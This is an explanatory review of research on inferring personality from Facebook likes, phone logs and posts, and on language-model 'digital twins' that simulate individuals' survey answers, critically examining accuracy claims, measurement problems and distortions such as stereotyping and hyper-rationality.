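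The computer's accuracy depended on how many likes it had. According to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015), it needed 10 likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average Facebook user had about 227, too few for the computer to do better than a spouse. The median volunteer in the 2013 study had only 68. If these thresholds applied to that sample, a friend would have been more accurate than the computer for about half the people in it.

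In the press release, the researchers say that artificial intelligence "has a potential to know us better than our closest companions do". There are several reasons to doubt that the comparison supports this claim.

The friends filled in a questionnaire with only 10 items, about two per trait, so their answers are a noisy record of what they think. If the questionnaire's reliability was 0.6, the friends' underlying opinions would have correlated 0.49 ÷ √0.6, or 0.63, with the volunteers' scores, which is higher than the computer's correlation. But reliability depends partly on how one measures it. *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits* (Marengo and Settanni, 2024) describes another ten-item questionnaire whose paired items agree only moderately (0.38 to 0.72), but whose retest correlations are 0.79 to 0.90. With those retest figures, the friends' corrected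 correlation would be between 0.52 and 0.55, just below the computer's.

A more serious problem is shared method bias. Accuracy was measured against self-reports, and the model had learned from thousands of self-reports while the friends had not. If people who like motivational quotations tend to rate themselves as tidier than they are, the model scores better by predicting the inflated rating, and a friend who knows how tidy the person really is scores worse for giving a lower one.

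Likes are also partly self-presentation. They were public by default when Kosinski and colleagues collected them, and Hinds and Joinson (2019) point out in *Human and Computer Personality Prediction From Digital Footprints* that people can use the internet for anything from self-enhancement to identity fraud. Someone who wants to seem cultured may like a theatre's page and also agree with "I enjoy art" on a questionnaire. The model can then predict the answer well even if the person never goes to the theatre.

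Bailey, Matz and colleagues (2020), in *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, measured the distance between 10,560 Facebook users' self-rated traits and the traits that computers predicted from their likes or posts. They called a small distance authenticity and assumed that a large one meant the user was presenting an idealised self. Youyou worked on both this study and the 2015 one, which counted the same gap as the computer's error. The gap must contain both error and idealisation, and given correlations of around 0.5, probably a good deal of error. The link between authenticity and well-being was also weak. When the researchers took the users' traits into account, the standardised coefficient for likes fell from 0.11 to 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect relation.

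### Life outcomes as a reply

Youyou and colleagues addressed the complaint about self-report by comparing how well each kind of judgment predicted outcomes outside the questionnaire, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgments predicted these outcomes better than the friends' judgments did, and predicted some of them better than the volunteers' ratings of themselves. A model that only copied people's self-descriptions should not be able to predict outcomes better than those self-descriptions do.

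This is the best evidence in the computer's favour, but it doesn't show that the computer judged personality. Likes contain a lot of information besides traits. Kosinski and colleagues had already predicted political views and substance use from likes without using a personality score. An "openness" score predicted from likes for satirical news programmes will also partly reflect politics, so it will predict political attitudes well even if it estimates openness poorly.

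In one of Novikov and colleagues' simulated examples, predictions of a trait correlate 0.5 with the trait and 0.87 with an outcome, even though the trait and the outcome are uncorrelated. This could happen if, for example, a quarter of the variation in predicted extraversion scores came from extraversion and three-quarters came from age, and age and extraversion were unrelated. The predictions would then correlate √0.25, or 0.5, with extraversion and √0.75, or 0.87, with age. They would therefore be good at predicting outcomes that depend on age, such as needing reading glasses, even if those outcomes had no relation to extraversion.

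The study also found that computer models agreed with one another more than human judges did. This adds little evidence that the models are accurate, since models fitted to the same questionnaires are likely to make the same mistakes.

A fairer contest would test the computer and the friends against a criterion that neither had learned from, such as coded sound recordings from ordinary days. The friends would fill in the long questionnaire, and the researchers would fit weights to their answers as they do to likes. The computer might still win on some traits. The 2015 result is remarkable but narrower than the headline. It shows that likes can predict how people describe themselves slightly better than a friend's ten answers can.

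### Beyond one app

Other studies have mostly found lower correlations. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) combined earlier results and found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Predictions improved when they used several kinds of footprint and demographics. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports that Marengo and Montag (2020) found a similar average of about 0.3 in a meta-analysis of Facebook studies.

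*Digital data and personality* (2024), a larger review, found higher correlations for human judges than for computers, the reverse of the 2015 result. Across 42 studies of computer prediction, the average correlation with self-reports was 0.30. Across studies of human judgment, which covered 24,124 individuals, the averages ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. The human and computer studies had different targets and different data, so the review's comparison is less direct than the 2015 study's. Still, next to the review's average, the 2015 study's 0.56 looks unusually high for a computer, and it came from an unusually large sample.

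Phone logs are a useful comparison because they record behaviour, such as charging the phone, that people don't usually do to impress others. In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) logged more than 25 million events on 624 volunteers' phones over 30 days. They turned the events into thousands of variables, such as the number of outgoing calls a day, the time of the last phone use at night and the distance travelled. They then fitted a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees and can capture nonlinear relationships.

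| Trait or narrower facet | Median correlation with self-report |
|---|---|
| Sociableness (part of extraversion) | 0.40 |
| Extraversion | 0.37 |
| Self-consciousness (part of emotional stability) | 0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 |
| Openness | 0.29 |
| Agreeableness | 0.05 |

The abstract's figures of 0.37 for broad traits and 0.40 for facets are the results for the best-predicted trait and the best-predicted facet. The models successfully predicted 57 per cent of the traits and facets. Some of the cues are specific. For example, people who unplugged their phones with more charge tended to get higher predictions for love of order.

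The failure on agreeableness makes sense given what a phone records. It can log that Teresa rang the pharmacy on Monday and how long the call lasted, but not whether she was patient when the pharmacy had lost the prescription again.

Accuracy at this level comes from combining many weak signals. Marengo and Settanni grouped ten years of likes from 601 Italian Facebook users into 20 topics and correlated each topic with each personality trait. The strongest correlations, positive or negative, were only about 0.10 to 0.15 in size, and no topic correlated even that strongly with agreeableness or emotional stability. Adjusting for age, gender and education made little difference, so the correlations did not merely reflect demographics.

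Conscientious people liked fewer pages of almost every kind, including those of charities and political organisations (−0.12). A model fitted to these data might lower its estimate of Teresa's conscientiousness because she liked the brain-injury charity. But she liked it because of Dan, and her actual score is 4.6 out of 5.

### Language models as readers

A researcher can paste someone's posts into a language model and ask for five trait scores, which is known as zero-shot prediction. This makes the comparison with friends fairer in one respect, because the model has not been fitted to thousands of other users' questionnaires.

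GPT models' personality estimates are close in accuracy to the average for fitted models. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that Peters and Matz used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate personality from Facebook posts, and that the estimates correlated between 0.29 and 0.33 with self-reports. It also reports that Piastra and Catellani found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40 when they gave ChatGPT-4 other written texts. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, so high confidence is not a reason for a tester to put extra trust in an estimate of Teresa's anxiety.

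Correlations vary widely across studies. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews experiments with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 and another with mostly null or negative results, in which only agreeableness reached 0.25. It repeatedly criticizes researchers for not reporting how the trait scores were distributed or how much text each person had written. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether one model performed better than another or just had an easier sample. Differences in the text may explain most of the variation, as they seemed to in the GPT-4 chatbot experiment mentioned earlier.

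Labels matter as much as text. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* points out that earlier evaluations relied largely on synthetic data or on labels from crowd workers. A label from a stranger who has read the same text is much easier to predict than a self-report. Novikov and colleagues describe a study in which a program judged Flickr users from the pictures they had marked as favourites on the photo-sharing site. Its predictions of extraversion correlated 0.70 with the impressions of strangers who had seen the same pictures, and 0.28 with the users' own scores. The program had learned what sort of person the pictures suggest, which is closer to reputation than to identity. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* describes an experiment with better labels, in which 155 Czech participants each wrote four short texts, and both the participants and their partners filled in a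 44-item questionnaire about the participants.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, found that GPT-4o and a smaller version of it came closer to self-reported traits when prompted to estimate the person's answer to each of ten questionnaire items before calculating the traits. This may be because evidence for "is reserved" is easier to find in a conversation than evidence for "extraversion". But the method steers the model towards predicting how the person would fill in that questionnaire, which the researchers also used to score the model.

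A correlation of 0.3 doesn't show that the posts supplied the information, so Di Cursi and colleagues also ran their models without any posts. All these experiments used models that are now well behind the best, and a newer model may make better use of the same text.

### What a predicted trait is worth

Suppose a company tells Teresa's employer that it can measure personality from staff emails with "86 per cent accuracy". Many companies and researchers use that word. Of the 218 model-building studies that Novikov and colleagues reviewed, 96 reported accuracy and 40 reported nothing else. Sometimes accuracy means the share of people whom the model puts in the right half of the scale, and sometimes it means the closeness measure, 1 − MAD/range. If scores run from 1 to 5 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, predicting the average score for everyone gives a closeness of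 0.86.

The next question for the company is whether it tested the model on new people. Only 44 of the 220 papers in the full review reported using separate data for fitting the model, choosing its settings and running the final test. One of those 44 still reported near-perfect correlations with observers' ratings, even though people who take the same test twice don't get exactly the same scores. For self-reported traits, Novikov and colleagues put the credible upper limit for correlations at 0.42 to 0.48. By comparison, two different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate between 0.6 and 0.9 on the same trait.

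A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 0.4², or 16 per cent, of the variation in people's scores and leaves 84 per cent unexplained. The typical error falls by only 8 per cent compared with calling everyone average. If the company sorts staff into the more and less extraverted halves, it will be right about 63 times in 100. (The figure of 70 in 100 given earlier for the same correlation applies when both variables have only two values, whereas here the company has cut two continuous scores in half.)

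Like the teacher's IQ estimates, predictions this weak have to stay near the middle to keep their errors small. If extraversion averages 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.7, about two-thirds of the staff will receive a prediction between 2.9 and 3.5. Teresa, one of the quietest people in the building, has a real score of 2.1. People with her score will receive a prediction of about 3.0 on average, close to the staff mean, because the expected prediction moves only 16 per cent of the way from the mean to the real score.

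The predictions are still useful for targeting groups. If an advertiser picks the tenth of users with the highest predicted extraversion, the group's actual average will be about 0.7 standard deviations above everyone else's. Some of those users will be introverts, but that matters little to the advertiser. The same predictions are a bad basis for deciding whether to promote Teresa, because they may be wrong about her.

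The five predicted traits may also contain fewer than five separate pieces of information. Novikov and colleagues found two studies that reported enough to check this, and in both the predicted traits correlated more strongly with one another than the self-reported traits did. A predicted trait often correlated less strongly with its self-reported counterpart than with the other predicted traits. In a separate study of software developers, two dimensions accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in all five predicted traits. A likely cause is that the model uses the same few signals to predict every trait. If it infers from Teresa's likes that she is over fifty, it may raise her conscientiousness score and lower her openness score together, and a reader could mistake the effect of her age for two separate findings about her personality.

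Models predict less accurately when they are applied to a new kind of data. Researchers tested a model fitted to Facebook posts on transcribed speech, and one fitted to transcribed speech on Facebook posts. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.60 in one comparison and from 0.61 to 0.53 in the other, on a measure where guessing scores about 0.5. In another study, where both the type of text and the source of the labels changed, the predictions were worse than predicting the average for everyone. A company that fitted its model to tweets therefore can't assume that it works on payroll emails.

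There is less research on predicting values, and the correlations are even lower. Novikov and colleagues list results from two studies that predicted Schwartz's ten values from social-network profiles, subscriptions, phone apps and visited websites. The results, converted to correlations, range from 0.08 to 0.35. For benevolence, which Teresa ranks first, the correlations range from 0.09 to 0.22 across the four kinds of record. A correlation of 0.22 reduces the squared error by only about 5 per cent.

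## How well do language-model twins reproduce a person's answers?

A digital twin, unlike a footprint model, can attempt a question that nobody has answered before. The results of the two best-known tests of twins seem to conflict. In 2024 Park and colleagues reported that their twins matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. In 2025 Peng and colleagues reported that twins' answers correlated only about 0.2 with people's answers.

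### A thousand interviews

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which followed a script and added its own follow-up questions. The script came from an earlier project, so the researchers could not have tailored it to their tests. The scripted questions covered, for example, people's life stories and whether they or anyone close to them had been arrested.

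The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. The other games involve trusting a partner, repaying trust, paying into a common pot and cooperating when cheating would pay better. Two weeks later the participants repeated everything except the interview.

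The original twins ran on GPT-4o. Before answering any questions, the model wrote notes on each transcript in the role of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. It then received the transcript and the most relevant notes, and reasoned about each answer option before choosing. The twins' normalized scores were 0.85 for the General Social Survey, 0.80 for the Big Five and 0.66 for the economic games.

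In a revised version of the paper, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park and colleagues reported normalized accuracies on the General Social Survey of 0.83 for interviews, 0.82 for surveys, 0.86 for both together and 0.74 for demographics alone. The earlier advantage of interviews over surveys had nearly vanished, which matters because a questionnaire is much easier to collect than a two-hour conversation.

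However, the survey twins had the participant's answers to every survey question except the one they had to predict. If Teresa has already said how much confidence she has in the press and the Supreme Court, her confidence in Congress is easier to guess. In a check on 100 participants, Park and colleagues removed the whole block of related questions, and the survey twins' raw accuracy fell from 64 to 60 per cent. The interview twins scored 64 per cent on the same people. A survey may therefore be as good as an interview only when it covers the subject of the new question.

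For the latest version, from November 2026, Park and colleagues rebuilt the twins with Claude Opus 5.5. They also left out 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The figures below are raw scores.

| What the twin received | Survey answers matched | Big Five correlation | Big Five error (1–5 scale) | Error in games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
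| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Always choosing the most common answer would have matched 59.3 per cent of the survey answers, so demographics added very little. The survey and interview together closed 12.4 points of the 19.1-point gap between the demographic twins and the participants' own consistency, or about 65 per cent. This is good evidence that the model used what individuals had told it. The self-written paragraph didn't help, perhaps because people leave out what a stranger would need to know.

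The Big Five correlations make the weaker twins look better than they are because, like Glenn's 0.91, they compare scores within one person. The demographic twins reached a correlation of 0.73, yet their average error was 0.65, the same as predicting the average score for everyone. Judged by average error, only the twins given surveys or interviews captured much about anyone's personality.

On the economic games, predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28. All of these twins came within 0.01 of that, and the ones with surveys or interviews did no better than the others. After a two-hour conversation with Teresa, a model would predict how much of $10 she would give a stranger about as well as someone who simply guessed the average amount. People's choices were fairly stable over two weeks, so a twin could in principle have done better than the average. Park and colleagues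 suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

The interview transcript contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. Replacing each transcript with a bullet-point summary kept 91 per cent of the interview's advantage over demographics, so the facts mattered much more than how the person talked.

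Deleting a random 80 per cent of each interview still left 74 per cent of the advantage. The useful facts probably come up repeatedly, or a few of them are enough for most questions. But if Teresa mentioned her promise about Dan only once, that cut would remove it four times out of five, and losing it might hardly change her average score.

Three of the researchers later founded Simile, the company that raised $100 million. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but revised the paper afterwards.

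### Twin-2K-500 and the Columbia mega-study

Toubia and colleagues (2025) built their twins entirely from questionnaires. Their public dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. Each person spent a total of about two and a half hours answering them over four sessions. More than half of the questions come from personality tests. The rest cover demographics, reasoning and knowledge, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases, and whether the person would buy certain products at certain prices.

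*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) describes the original test, which held out 88 questions from 17 tasks. The twins, running on GPT-4.1-mini, were 71.7 per cent accurate, compared with 81.7 per cent for people repeating their own answers. They also reproduced about half of the experimental effects found in the human participants.

Peng and colleagues then invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording the planned outcomes before collecting the data. The 164 outcomes included attitudes to hiring algorithms, willingness to share news articles and interest in particular jobs. Each twin received all its human counterpart's answers from Twin-2K-500, about 128,000 characters of text, and then the same new questions. The study was published in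 *Science Advances* in 2026 (volume 12, article eaeh8260, as cited by Park and colleagues).

| What the model received | Accuracy (1 − MAD/range) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over giving it demographics, a difference that could easily be chance. The answers improved the correlation more, so the twins were somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom. But a model with no personal data reached a correlation of 0.080, because participants saw different versions of some questions and the model responded to the wording. Some of the twins' correlation of 0.197 may therefore come from differences between the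 questions rather than between the people.

Correlations were also higher for questions about personality, conflict and how people interact with technology than for questions about politics or questions where one answer would make the person look good. The twins seemed to give that answer more often than people did.

Peng and colleagues tested whether the data or the language model caused the twins' weak predictions by giving the same personal data to XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method. Unlike a twin, XGBoost needs other people's answers to a new question before it can predict anyone's. Even with answers from 650 people, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the weakness therefore arose because the earlier answers contained little information about the new ones, or at least little that either method could extract. The twins' average correlation was about the same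 as that of XGBoost trained on 180 people, so twins are useful to a researcher who has no answers to the new question yet.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions. One is insufficient individuation, meaning that twins stay too close to what the model would say for anybody. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed on average by 0.175 from those of a model with no personal data and by 0.252 from the real people's answers.

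A similar problem is that twins can stereotype people by their demographics. The full twins were only 0.132 away from twins given nothing but demographic facts. Teresa's twin, for example, might answer much like a model of any woman in Ohio of her age, education and politics.

Both comparisons make the twins look slightly less accurate than they are. People misread questions and have bad nights, so even a perfect model of Teresa's usual opinions would sometimes get her answers wrong. Two versions of the same language model don't differ from each other for those reasons. The nearly equal accuracy of the full and demographic twins is better evidence of stereotyping, because human inconsistency affects both scores.

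Representation bias means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. They did better for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views.

Peng and colleagues found ideological biases in the twins, most of them unrelated to the left-right divide. The twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts and more likely to believe that people are fair and can be trusted. A company that asked twins whether job applicants mind being screened by software would get too favourable an answer.

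Hyper-rationality means that twins' answers show too much knowledge and overly good reasoning. On questions with correct answers, such as those about fees and surcharges, twins tended to show perfect knowledge. They showed no default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a newly designed experiment, but a strong one in a classic experiment, probably because the model's training data described it. A twin that shows a well-known bias may therefore be reproducing published accounts of that bias.

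Zhang and Ma found much the same with other models. In one task, people see a number before estimating how many countries there are in Africa, and their estimates shift towards that number. The twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max answered 54, the correct number, 99.95 per cent of the time. In another task, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries some risk, even though refusing is more dangerous. Between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the twins refused, depending on the model.

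Some of the distortions shrink with better data. Park and colleagues repeated several of the tests with their Opus 5.5 twins. Twins given only demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent of the time. Twins given an interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent. With the richer data, the gap in accuracy between education groups also fell from 6.9 points to 2.7, and the twins' spread of answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 of the human spread. But the richer data did not reduce hyper-rationality in the economic games, where the twins still tended to choose whatever would earn the most money.

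### Why the headline results differ

The figures of 0.85 and 0.2 are different statistics. The 0.85 is a ratio, and even twins given only demographics scored about 0.7. The 0.2 is a correlation across people, which is near zero for a model that can't tell people apart. This explains only part of the difference, because on survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues also estimated correlations with people's answers, and their best twins reached 0.64. Their method allows for coarse answer options and usually gives somewhat higher values than an ordinary correlation, but not three times higher.

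The questions also differed. The General Social Survey asks about work, family, religion and politics, and many of the answers are facts about someone's life or opinions they have held for years. The kind of question made a large difference in the question-by-question results that Park and colleagues give for their earlier GPT-4o twins. The twins were right about marital status 97 per cent of the time. The correlation was 0.71 for party identification, but only 0.24 for whether most people can be trusted and 0.22 for confidence in Congress. The last two correlations are close to the average in the mega-study.

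Many of the mega-study's questions were about people's reactions to something new, such as a news article or a job advertisement. Those reactions were probably less stable than their religion or party, which would limit how well any model could predict them. The General Social Survey has also been running for half a century, and models' training data presumably includes a great deal about its results. This could help a model infer one of Teresa's answers from another, though it wouldn't reveal her answers directly.

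Finally, the two sets of twins received different information. Park and colleagues' best twins had an account of the person's life and the person's answers to the rest of the same survey. The Columbia twins had mostly results from personality and reasoning tests, and Teresa's score on a reasoning test is little help in predicting whether she would share a particular article.

Conventional methods also did much better on Park and colleagues' data than on the mega-study's. Decision trees trained on other participants' answers matched 72.6 per cent of survey answers, almost exactly as many as the best Opus twins. In the mega-study, XGBoost did only moderately better than the twins. The difference between the two studies therefore seems to come more from the questions and the data than from the language models.

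### Choosing what to tell the twin

Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has interviewed households since 1984 and was not designed for this purpose. They took 500 people from its 2023 round. Each twin received up to 766 of the person's answers and predicted 183 others. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8 per cent, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.590. In the same set-up but with only demographics, Gemma 4's accuracy was 74.8 per cent and Qwen 3's correlation was 0.299.

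Kinzinger and Hartmann's correlation of 0.590 is about three times the mega-study's, but they chose the hidden questions at random from the same questionnaire, which made their test easier. A twin could predict an answer about someone's housing after seeing that person's other answers about housing. Only about seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, while about 41 concerned migration and integration. The result shows that a model can fill in missing facts about a person's circumstances, but it is weak evidence that it can predict what the person cares about.

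Giving the twins more of a person's answers generally made them better at reproducing that person's answers, though the last quarter added little. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that choosing the questions on which people's answers vary most worked no better than choosing questions at random, although they had expected those questions to be the most useful. A question's relevance to the one being predicted seems to matter more than how much its answers vary. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to a Big Five questionnaire, using a selection of closely related information worked nearly as well as using all the information they had.

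Deng and colleagues automated the search for relevant answers. They used 40 questions from Twin-2K-500 that show a product and a price, such as a box of juice pouches for $9.43, and ask whether the person would buy it. A language model read the questions and proposed six characteristics that might affect people's choices. For each characteristic, it found the relevant answers in each person's survey. The researchers then compared predictions made with and without those answers for 20 people and 20 products.

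Two characteristics passed, restraint in spending and a liking for unusual brands, which together drew on only seven survey questions. The procedure also produced written rules for when each should affect the prediction. The researchers then tested these rules, unchanged, on 30 other people and 20 other products, using answers that people had given on two occasions. With GPT-5.4-nano, accuracy on the first set of answers rose from 0.573 with the full survey to 0.623 with the rules, and on the second set from 0.558 to 0.626.

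People gave the same answer both times in 85 per cent of cases, and tossing a coin would score 50 per cent, so the improved twins were still closer to guessing than to people's own consistency. But people can inspect the twins' rules. If Teresa's twin turns down the juice because she is careful with money, Teresa can say whether that is her reason. This is hard to do when the model has read 128,000 characters and given only an answer.

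### People far from the average

Language-model twins can have a low average error even when they are far off for some people. Di Cursi and colleagues built twins of 125 Facebook users from their posts. On openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the population. But the error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest openness and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. The typical user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model could do well on average by rating everyone as open to new experiences.

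The average user's posts came to fewer than 900 words, which may not be enough to identify an unusual person. Di Cursi and colleagues also ran a test in which they gave the models each person's true Big Five scores instead of posts. GPT-4's questionnaire answers generally matched the scores, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. The smaller models, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, matched them less reliably. A twin can therefore fail to infer a person's traits from their posts, or fail to answer consistently with those traits even when they are given.

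Zhang and Ma found a similar pull towards the middle in every task from Twin-2K-500. The twins' answers tended to be too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones.

### Can twins replace some of the people?

A researcher might accept all these errors if twins reduced the number of people needed for a survey. Wang and colleagues tested whether they do, using prediction-powered inference. Suppose a pollster wants to know the average support for a school tax in Ohio. The pollster surveys some residents, and also collects answers from twins of those residents and of many others. The pollster starts with the twins' average for the larger group, then adds the average difference (real answer minus twin's answer) among the surveyed residents. If twins are 5 points too favourable to the tax, this correction subtracts those 5 points.

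Twins can reduce the number of people a pollster needs to survey, by an amount that depends on how closely the twins' answers correlate with people's answers. With a very large number of twins, the variance of the estimate falls by at most the square of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2 the reduction is 4 per cent, so 960 people plus the twins give as precise an estimate as 1,000 people alone. At 0.59 it is 35 per cent, so about 650 people would be enough. In practice the reduction is smaller, because the number of twins is limited and the pollster has to estimate the correlation from the people who did answer.

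Suppose half the participants in an experiment read that a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients, and half read that 400 will die. People and twins may both like the treatment better in the first version, and this alone would make their answers correlate. For twins to reduce the number of participants needed, they must also predict who likes the treatment more than others who read the same version. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the correlation after subtracting the average for each version.

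Across 12 experiments in Twin-2K-500, the median correlation between people's answers and those of their original GPT-4.1-mini twins, calculated within each version of an experiment, was 0.028. In the framing experiment, the correlation was 0.003, so the twins gave almost no information about which people differed from the average, even though the wording shifted answers by similar amounts on average (0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins). The highest correlation in any experiment was 0.260, which would reduce the variance by less than 7 per cent, and in that experiment the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

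These experiments are a hard test because personality may have little effect on how someone responds to a change of wording. So Wang and colleagues added a study in which Democrats and Republicans guessed how the other party felt about them, where at least one fact about each person was clearly relevant. They tried six models and several descriptions of each person. Newer models and more detailed descriptions improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

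### Do newer models do better?

The studies used very different models, and some of those models are now old.

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | GPT-4o, later Claude Opus 5.5 and a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B |
| Toubia and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1, with checks on GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and others |
| Zhang and Ma | Several DeepSeek and Qwen models, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b |
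| Di Cursi and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Qwen 3, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.4-nano, with checks on GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini, then six models including GPT-5.4 |

The clearest improvement is in Park and colleagues' study, where Opus 5.5 matched 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more survey answers than GPT-4o. But twins with only demographics gained almost as much as those with both an interview and survey answers. The newer model therefore seems better at predicting people in general, without making noticeably better use of what each person had said. Its answers also varied less from one run to the next, and after correcting for each model's inconsistency, the researchers found no detectable difference between the two models on the survey.

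Opus 5.5, the newer model, did worse than GPT-4o on some measures. Park and colleagues also ran five psychology experiments on people and twins. The interview twins exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 3.3 with GPT-4o and 5.2 with Opus 5.5. When twins were given only demographics, the spread of their answers was 94 per cent of the human spread with GPT-4o and 70 per cent with Opus 5.5.

Other comparisons show little or no progress. None of the newer models that Peng and colleagues tried did better overall than GPT-4.1, which reached a correlation of 0.232 at its least random setting. In the same study, Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did worse. When Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the full survey, it did not consistently beat the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano. In Zhang and Ma's study, the newest DeepSeek model reproduced 11 of 16 human biases, compared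 with 7 for its predecessors, but was no more accurate.

Fine-tuning on other people's answers helped more than changing the model. When Park and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B the interviews and survey answers, it matched 69.0 per cent of people's answers. After training on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, it matched 75.2 per cent, more than Opus 5.5 did. The same training with only demographics reached 62.2 per cent, so the personal data still mattered. But this method requires other people's answers to the same question or a similar one. To predict whether Teresa would take the job in Columbus, the researchers would first have to ask many other people about a similar job, and few of them would have made a promise like hers.

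## Does the likeness hold outside the questionnaire?

Most of these studies tested twins on survey questions, often about subjects their targets had already discussed. The mega-study's questions were new, and its twins did much worse. A model that acts for Teresa would have to respond to events that nobody asked her about and situations that bring out different sides of her, possibly for years after her interview. It would also deal with people who know her, and they may notice mistakes that wouldn't show up in a questionnaire.

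### When the circumstances change

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict how someone's opinion will respond to a change in the facts. Of more than 120 people recruited, 54 remained after quality checks. Participants rated their support for policies on health care, surveillance cameras and housing density from 1 to 10, and rated how much various reasons, such as privacy, mattered to them. They then gave new ratings for hypothetical changes, such as keeping camera footage for only two days and checking it only after a problem. A chatbot also interviewed them about their reasoning, with 8 to 20 questions and answers per interview.

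The models received the interviews and were tested on 1,742 items. Of these, 356 were about current beliefs, such as whether more reliable technology would make the person more favourable to cameras. The other 1,386 were about the person's ratings in the new scenarios.

| | Current beliefs | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| Always the most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
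| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The people themselves, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

The new-scenario scores count a prediction as correct if it is within two points on the ten-point scale, so a prediction of 6 is correct if Teresa answers 8. Even so, the best model closed only 38 per cent of the gap between the most common answer and people's own consistency, compared with 62 per cent for current beliefs. Both percentages are rough, because the consistency figures come from just 13 people.

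Some models did no better in the new scenarios than always guessing the most common answer. GPT-5-mini and Qwen-max both scored between 58 and 59 per cent. They did much better than that baseline at predicting whether a person's support would rise, fall or stay the same, scoring about 77 per cent compared with 18 per cent.

The interviews helped GPT-4o in the new scenarios. It was right 40 per cent of the time when given only the person's demographics, 63 per cent when given their own interview and survey answers, and 39 per cent when given someone else's interview on the same topic.

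But the benefit hardly carried over from one topic to another. When GPT-4o had to predict people's views on one policy from their interviews about a different one, its accuracy in new scenarios fell to 45 per cent. Its accuracy on current beliefs fell from 75 to 59 per cent, about the same as with demographics alone. Li and colleagues conclude that models match each question to related remarks rather than working from a consistent picture of the person. That may be true, but Teresa's opinion of cameras may also be little help in predicting her opinion of apartment blocks. If Dan read only her camera interview and couldn't predict her views on housing either, missing information would explain the model's errors better than faulty reasoning would.

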